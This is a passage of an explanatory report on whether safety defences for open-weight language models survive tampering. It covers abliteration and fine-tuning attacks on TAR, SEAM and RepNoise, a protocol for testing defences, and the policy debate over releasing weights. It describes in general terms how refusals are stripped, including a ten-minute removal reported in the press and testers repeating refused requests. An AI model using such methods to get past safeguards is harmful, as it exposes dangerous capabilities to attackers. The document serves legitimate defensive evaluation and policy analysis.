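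For their headline figures, Kuo and colleagues prepared 96 versions of the edit, which differed in layer and strength, and counted a prompt as a success if any of the 96 edited models gave a harmful answer. They also report results for fewer attempts, which show how much the number of attempts affects the success rate. The "best single edit" here is the one that did best on a separate set of prompts.

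| Test set | Defence | No attack | One random edit | Best single edit | 20 random edits | All 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 4% | 58% | 39% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 5% | 6% | 19% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 4% | 84% | 49% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 5% | 8% | 56% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 30% | 40% | 66% | 77% |

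SEAM clearly fails on AdvBench, where one well-chosen edit made the model comply with 84% of the prompts. On HarmBench, the edit that ranked first on the separate prompts happened to do badly, but trying the top five gave a 90% success rate. For TAR on BeaverTails, by contrast, the best single edit raised the success rate only from 5% to 6%, so almost all of the 26% success rate came from choosing among 96 models separately for each prompt.

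An attacker can make 96 attempts per prompt, but has to recognise which answer is good. A high best-of-96 rate also doesn't mean that any one edited model is dangerous to share. Judge errors accumulate over the attempts too. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers and its errors were independent, the measured success rate would be about 62% for a model that never complied. Sampling 96 answers per prompt from the unedited defended model would be a useful control.

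The paper also gives conflicting success rates for TAR on HarmBench with all 96 edits, 33% in its main table and 77% in its table of budgets. The budget table gives 52% for five random edits. The best of 96 edits can't be worse than the best of five drawn from them, so the 33% can't describe the same experiment. It is close to the 30% for one random edit, which suggests that someone entered a result for a smaller budget, but only the researchers can confirm this. The undefended model reached 97%, so TAR's advantage is 64 points according to the main table and 20 according to the budget table.

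Another experiment in the paper used a different judge and a held-out part of BeaverTails. Abliteration succeeded on 83% of prompts with TAR and 99% without a defence, compared with 26% and 85% in the main results. Fine-tuning succeeded on 50.4% with TAR and 76.6% without it. TAR therefore offered some protection against both attacks in this experiment, but much less against abliteration than in the main results.

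Kuo and colleagues also built a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training. Alone, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded 76.8% of the time, no less often than without a defence. Adding ART to TAR brought the rates to 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. This is an improvement, but the model is still far from refusing reliably. The results also fit the one-weight example, in which training protects against the attack it simulates but not necessarily against others. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations at much lower cost.

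In these experiments, abliteration did little further damage to the defended models' knowledge. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU before abliteration and 48.4% after. The defence had caused the larger loss, since the undefended model scored 68.0%.

### Small changes that overturn a claim

A defence can also fail against the same attack that its developers tested. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the original papers claimed these defences could resist.

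The developers of RepNoise had reported that a defended Llama 2 7B still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the attack with the same weights, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples and used five random seeds. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack. Without the shuffling, they reproduced the original result, so the reported figure was accurate for one favourable order of the data.

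A single run is weak evidence for a defence, because an attacker can repeat the attack until it works. Even five failed attacks leave much uncertainty. If the attack breaks the safeguard in a share $p$ of runs, the largest $p$ compatible with five failures at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1 - p)^5 = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 45\%$. Bringing this limit down to 5% would take 59 failed attacks in a row.

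TAR also did worse when the data was reordered. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested the version that suppresses biological knowledge, because TAR's developers had claimed only a marginal benefit for refusals. They found that, besides randomness, a different implementation of the same fine-tuning procedure, slightly different training settings, or a different prompt format in the final test can reverse a result. They also found that evaluations can miss important side effects of a defence. Methods described as making a model "unlearn" information often leave it in a form that is easy to recover.

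The prompt format deserves particular attention because changing it does not alter the model. If a defended model scores poorly in one format and well in another, the low score reflects difficulty with the format rather than missing knowledge, and an attacker can use the format that works.

Qi, Wei and colleagues describe an earlier version of the TAR paper that claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, whereas a later version claims hundreds. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have confirmed only several hundred at best.

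### What the defences may still achieve

Qi, Wei and colleagues accept that these methods may make attacks harder in some cases. They compare a well-defined claim about them to the rating of a safe. One standard certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to a buyer, though nobody takes it to mean that the safe is unbreakable.

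Volkov estimates that the computing for a fine-tuning attack on Llama 3 8B costs less than 50 cents. A defence that made the attack 100 times as expensive would still leave the cost below $50, which is too little to deter a determined attacker. The extra expertise required might deter more people than the price would.

Defences work better against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data, and tuned two defences against that attack. One of them, Booster, trains the model to be less sensitive to harmful updates. It cut the StrongREJECT score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. A version of TAR lowered the score on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the loss of utility in five of six cases. Against the full-strength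 attack, every score was still at least 0.82.

Such a defence could help a developer whose fine-tuning data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, or a company that limits how customers fine-tune a hosted model. Resistance to accidental damage is worth claiming separately, because a defence can provide it without stopping an attacker who can keep trying.

A more ambitious response is to simulate stronger attacks. TAR's simulated attacks are short because it needs new ones for every update to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which runs a long attack once, records the total change in the weights, $\delta$, and reuses it for many updates. The loss is

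$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts safe answers. The first term keeps it safe after the recorded attack and the second keeps it safe before one, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. Suppose an attack takes 200 steps and the defender makes 1,000 updates. A new attack for each update would take 200,000 steps, but reusing each attack for 20 updates takes only 10,000.

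The paper also gives a theoretical reason for simulating longer attacks. The bound on the error in the defender's gradient tightens as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one, and reusing a simulated attack for a limited time adds little error. But the proof assumes that the simulated attack uses the same data and learning rate as the real one, which no defender can ensure.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 1.5B, a much smaller model than Llama 3 8B, and an attack that fine-tunes all of the model's weights. The table compares ASRs after attacks with three sets of harmful data. In each cell, the first figure is for a model with ordinary safety fine-tuning and the second is for PATCHER. HEx-PHI is the set of 330 instructions that Qi, Zeng and colleagues used to test Llama 2.

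| Attacker's data | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 56.0% → 18.2% | 38.8% → 18.1% | 58.6% → 26.5% |
| Second set | 70.4% → 37.1% | 29.8% → 18.8% | 66.6% → 47.8% |
| Third set | 76.1% → 71.4% | 25.2% → 15.7% | 71.1% → 57.3% |

PATCHER did better in all nine comparisons, but its benefit depended heavily on the attacker's data. The abstract reports relative reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8%, which come from the first dataset in the table. With the third dataset, the relative reduction on AdvBench is only 6%. An attacker would choose the data that works best, so the third dataset is more relevant to a worst-case claim.

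TAR had an ASR between 72% and 97% in these tests, worse than ordinary fine-tuning every time. In Kuo and colleagues' fine-tuning test, it was the strongest of the five existing defences compared. The model, attack and implementation all differed, so neither result refutes the other. But because TAR ranked last in one paper and first in the other, researchers with no competing defence of their own should test it.

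### A protocol for testing a claimed defence

Before running any attack, the evaluator should write down the claim being tested, including the safeguard, the attacker's access and budget, and the result that would count as failure. "Keeps the StrongREJECT score below 0.3 against 40 trials of fine-tuning, each on at most 1,000 examples" is specific enough to test, while "resists tampering" is too vague. The specific claim covers only fine-tuning and doesn't imply anything about ablation.

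1. **Measure the cost of the defence.** Compare the defended and undefended models before any attack, on knowledge, long written answers, instruction-following and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The report should give absolute scores, as well as the loss from each later attack.

2. **Use several classes of attack.** For a general claim about open weights, these should include fine-tuning of all the weights and with adapters, directional ablation, altered embeddings and prompt attacks such as prefilling. Some tests should combine attacks, since an attacker can. Harmless fine-tuning belongs in the test too, with its own score.

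3. **Search against the defended model.** Reusing the settings that worked best on the original Llama 3 would favour the defence. The testers should know how the defence works, look for ways round it, and give the undefended model an equal search budget. They should repeat the strongest attacks with new random seeds and report the worst run as well as the average.

4. **Separate one good attack from many attempts.** The report should give the success rate of a single modified model, chosen on separate prompts, alongside any best-of-many rate. People should also check a sample of answers from every class of attack.

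5. **Have another team repeat it.** The developers should release the defended weights, the evaluation code and the exact prompt format, with access controls where the material is hazardous. The second team should first reproduce the original result, then vary the seeds, the software and the format, and finally try attacks of its own.

If the developers claim only that the defence makes attacks take more computing time, the evaluator should report the ratio of the times needed with and without it. The evaluator sets a target, such as a StrongREJECT score of 0.7 with at least 90% of the undefended model's utility, and measures the computing time needed to reach it from the defended and undefended models. If that takes 2 GPU-hours without the defence and 20 with it, the defence has increased the computing time tenfold for the attacks tested. If the search never reaches the target, the evaluator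 can report only that more computing time is needed than was tried.

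## What the results mean for releasing model weights

No defence has yet reliably kept Llama 3's refusals in place, so a developer that publishes a model's weights should assume that some people will use a version that refuses almost nothing. Whether to publish depends on how much that version adds to what those people could already do. A model too weak to help with anything dangerous is just as harmless without its refusals, but a very capable one could be dangerous even if only a few people modified it.

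### Marginal risk

Researchers call this added risk the marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a framework for assessing it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps:

1. Specify the threat, meaning who might do what with the model.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
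3. Assess the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of how much releasing the weights would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

An attack success rate contributes only to the fourth step, and only indirectly. A simple way to write the added harm is

$$\text{added harm} = (n_1 p_1 - n_0 p_0)\,h$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts at some crime, $p$ is the share that succeed, and $h$ is the average harm of a success. The subscript 0 stands for the world without the release and 1 for the world with it. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain fraud and 5% succeed, which makes 50 successes. If the release leads 100 more people to try and raises the success rate to 6%, there are 66 successes, so the release adds 16. If equally good tools were already available, it adds almost none. The tampered model's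 ASR could be 95% in both cases.

How much releasing the weights helps attackers depends on what evaluators compare the model with. A comparison with search engines shows whether the model helps more than the web does, which Meta's uplift studies tried to measure. Evaluators who compare it with other open-weight models should tamper with those models too, or they will mistake removable refusals for a real barrier. Closed models are the hardest to compare with, because attackers can't edit their weights and the company can filter answers and close accounts, but people sometimes get around these measures. The fair comparison is with the help an attacker can actually get from the closed model, which lies somewhere between what it gives an ordinary user and what it would give with no safeguards.

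Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models against the baselines needed to judge marginal risk, so the lack of evidence for added risk doesn't show that there is none.

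### Llama 3

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it was one of the strongest models of any kind. The best evidence on its marginal risk at that time comes from Meta's two uplift studies, which found no significant gain. However, the model used in those studies may still have refused harmful requests.

Attackers can now modify stronger open-weight models instead of Llama 3, and newer models are not consistently harder to strip of their refusals. Llama 3's marginal risk is therefore probably close to zero for any task where a better model would help. Withdrawing it would achieve little, since Meta can't recall the copies people already have.

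Removing the refusals has also become easy for people without technical training. In May 2026, the Financial Times reported a test it had run with Alice, an AI safety group. The Financial Times used a freely available program to remove Llama 3.3's safeguards in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' version of the story, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The modified model then answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to answer.

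The article is good evidence that removing refusals no longer takes expertise, which could raise the number of people who try to misuse a model. It's much weaker evidence about how useful the modified model is, because it gives no success rate, number of prompts or expert check of the answers. More detail about the hardware would also help, because Llama 3.3's 70 billion parameters fill about 35 GB even at 4 bits each, more than most home computers could hold in graphics memory.

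The program's author told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. The author's download figure doesn't show how many people use these models or intend harm, because one person can download a model repeatedly and many people want fewer refusals for innocent reasons. A business could also sell access to a modified model on its own servers, so its customers wouldn't need to download or run anything.

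Google responded that this kind of editing is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. The company that hosts the program's code said it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that people could misuse, because such code has educational value and benefits the security community. Meta declined to comment. A person close to Meta said the company assesses its open models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds ways to reduce that risk sufficiently. Alice did not notify the three companies before sharing its findings with the newspaper.

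### A much more capable model

The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for a model that no other open-weight model can match. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it performed about as well as closed models released seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. One of the open models occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

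If a developer published the weights of a model as good at hacking as the best closed model, attackers could use that capability without the controls that developers of closed models can apply. Those developers can monitor users, block requests and fix weaknesses in the safeguards, and these controls would be one of the main barriers between attackers and the capability. Attackers couldn't get the same help from a search engine, which can't carry out a long attack, or from other open-weight models, which would be less capable. Removing a model's refusals exposes whatever knowledge it contains, so the most capable model would be the most dangerous without them.

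If other open-weight models would catch up in six months anyway, the release brings the danger forward by six months. AISI describes this interval as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. Suppose open access to the capability would cause 10 serious incidents a month now, but only 4 a month once defenders have had six months to prepare. Releasing the model today would add up to 60 incidents before the other models caught up, and none after that. If the gap were one month, it would add 10.

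This calculation treats the other releases as given. If every developer reasons this way, each can conclude that its own release adds little risk, even if together they make a dangerous capability public. Small increases also compound, so if each of 20 releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the total rises by a factor of $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn of this effect in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An evaluator can guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed.

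### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI applied this approach to its own model in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise the developers of earlier open models, including Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the released version refuses harmful requests. They are right about the refusal tests but overlook Meta's uplift studies.

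The researchers therefore tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving general ability. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on hacking challenges. Most of the tampering studies on Llama 3 only removed refusals, whereas this one also tried to add dangerous skills.

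The results were compared with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse.

| Area | Result after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Biology, compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on average in tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio |
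| Biology, compared with open-weight models | Generally the most capable, but by small margins on most tests |
| Biology, compared with human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures |
| Cybersecurity | Little improvement from the training, and never better than o3; no model completed a simulated network attack without hints |

A model's test score can be misleading when the model refuses to answer. On one biology test, refusals hid most of the released model's ability. It scored about 0%, but after fine-tuning it beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%.

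OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well, on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model, but they don't present them as the only reason.

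The study is much more informative about the risks of release than a refusal rate is. Its comparison with other open-weight models is cautious, because the researchers didn't fine-tune those models and so probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 is less cautious, because attackers could not download the version the researchers tested, which never refused. That gpt-oss scored below it therefore doesn't show that attackers already had equivalent help. The researchers used that version as an upper limit on what attackers could extract from o3, and the true amount may have been much lower.

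OpenAI's researchers also acknowledge that better data or tools might have produced a more dangerous model, and that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the outcome, so the outside biology tests add some credibility. The findings describe the alternatives available in August 2025, and a more capable model would need a new study.

### Company and government policy

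Meta has since committed to similar tests. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, it promises to consider attackers who retrain an open-weight model, and to train the model on dangerous subjects before release to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. Meta also defines a catastrophic outcome as one that people can't currently bring about without general-purpose AI. This keeps the baseline fixed, because an outcome still counts even if rival AI models already make it achievable.

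The same document relaxed Meta's rule for models it rates "High" risk. Under the 2025 version, Meta would not release such a model, but it may now deploy one if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". Filters and monitoring might achieve this for a model on Meta's own servers, but a model with open weights needs safeguards that users can't remove.

Whether a model meets Meta's example criterion can depend on which attacks are tested. The criterion requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of requests related to biological weapons, and at least 40% under each of a typical set of attacks. Hossain and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct refused only about 10% of harmful requests after malicious fine-tuning, though they used different prompts. Meta does not specify whether its set of attacks includes fine-tuning, but if it does, a model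 that behaved similarly on Meta's test would fail the criterion.

In August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model and its first open-weight release since Llama 4. It scores 35 on a general index of ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick and 36 to 38 for three open-weight models from other developers. It therefore probably adds little general capability to what attackers can already download, though the index doesn't measure dangerous skills. Meta's framework requires a public safety report only for "frontier" models, which it defines by dangerous capability or by very large training runs. Muse Glimmer scores 22 points below Meta's closed model, Muse Spark 1.2, so it may well fall outside that requirement, in which case Meta had no duty under its framework to publish tampering tests for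 it.

Muse Spark 1.2 is a harder case. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta promised in August to publish the model's weights within a few weeks. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta had judged that the first Muse Spark's chemical and biological capabilities were probably high-risk before safeguards. It relied on several layers of safeguards to make that model acceptable for release in its Meta AI service, but not all of them would be included with the weights. To release a comparable model openly under its own rules, Meta would have to show either that the dangerous capability is lower or that the remaining safeguards still work after retraining.

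Few developers test for this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. It found that only one family met all four of the evaluation practices it proposes, and most met none.

Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, state that developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them, including with tests that account for fine-tuning. They add that hosting sites can deter many casual users by removing harmful versions, although determined people can still get copies elsewhere.

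The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk". It presumes such risk when a developer uses more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train a model, and Meta reported using $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ for Llama 3.1 405B. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. Refusal training alone would probably not meet this commitment for a model with open weights. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code.

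### The case for releasing the weights anyway

Supporters of open release can accept that safeguards are removable. They argue that the benefits are large and that, for most models, the marginal risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues list innovation, competition, transparency and more widely shared decision-making power among the benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and developers can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect.

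Open weights also help people study and defend against AI. Researchers found the refusal direction by examining the activations of open-weight models, which they could not have done through a chat window. AISI says that some of its safety research also requires access to weights. Restrictions take these benefits away from every honest user, while a determined attacker may choose another model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also argues that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). If he is right, a company that withholds its weights may change who supplies open models without making them safer.

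### The case for a capability threshold

Supporters of restriction can accept all of this for Llama 3, because their argument concerns models above some level of dangerous capability. It rests mainly on the fact that nobody can reverse a release. If a company publishes the weights and then discovers a dangerous ability, it can't withdraw them or make users install a fix. Supporters therefore prefer to wait when the evidence is uncertain, since a company that keeps a model closed for six months can still open it later.

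A threshold would also keep most of the benefits, because weaker models could stay open. Developers could release stronger models in stages, first to auditors and then to progressively larger groups, so that researchers and defenders get access before attackers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue for tiers of this kind, with weights open only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed.

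### The facts in dispute

The two sides agree more about Llama 3 than about the next generation of models, and much of their disagreement is about factual claims that researchers could test.

How much risk releasing a model's weights adds depends partly on how well the safeguards on closed models work. If skilled attackers can already get most of the dangerous help a closed model could give, releasing the weights of a similar model adds little for them, though it may still add a lot for less skilled people. Researchers could measure this directly by giving attackers of different skill levels the same task, with either a closed model or a modified open one.

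The risk of releasing a model's weights also depends on what else an attacker needs. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials and laboratory skill as well as information, so even an excellent model might not remove the main obstacle. A cyberattack requires much less besides software, so it is harder to argue that a highly capable model would add little. The right capability threshold for withholding weights may therefore differ between fields.

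They also disagree about timing. The case for release is stronger if rivals will publish an equivalent model within weeks, or if open weights help defenders fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them. A lead of many months would strengthen the case for waiting if defenders could do most of that work with closed access. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cybersecurity and gives little indication of how quickly organisations would use the extra time.

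Durable safeguards would narrow the dispute over releasing weights. For example, if filtering the pretraining data reliably kept dangerous knowledge out of a model, a developer could release a generally capable model without releasing that knowledge. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because much of the skill needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it.

Even with better data, the two sides could disagree about who has the burden of proof, because attack success rates can't settle that question. Supporters of openness may want evidence of added harm before anyone restricts a model, while supporters of thresholds may want evidence that a model is safe before anyone releases its weights.
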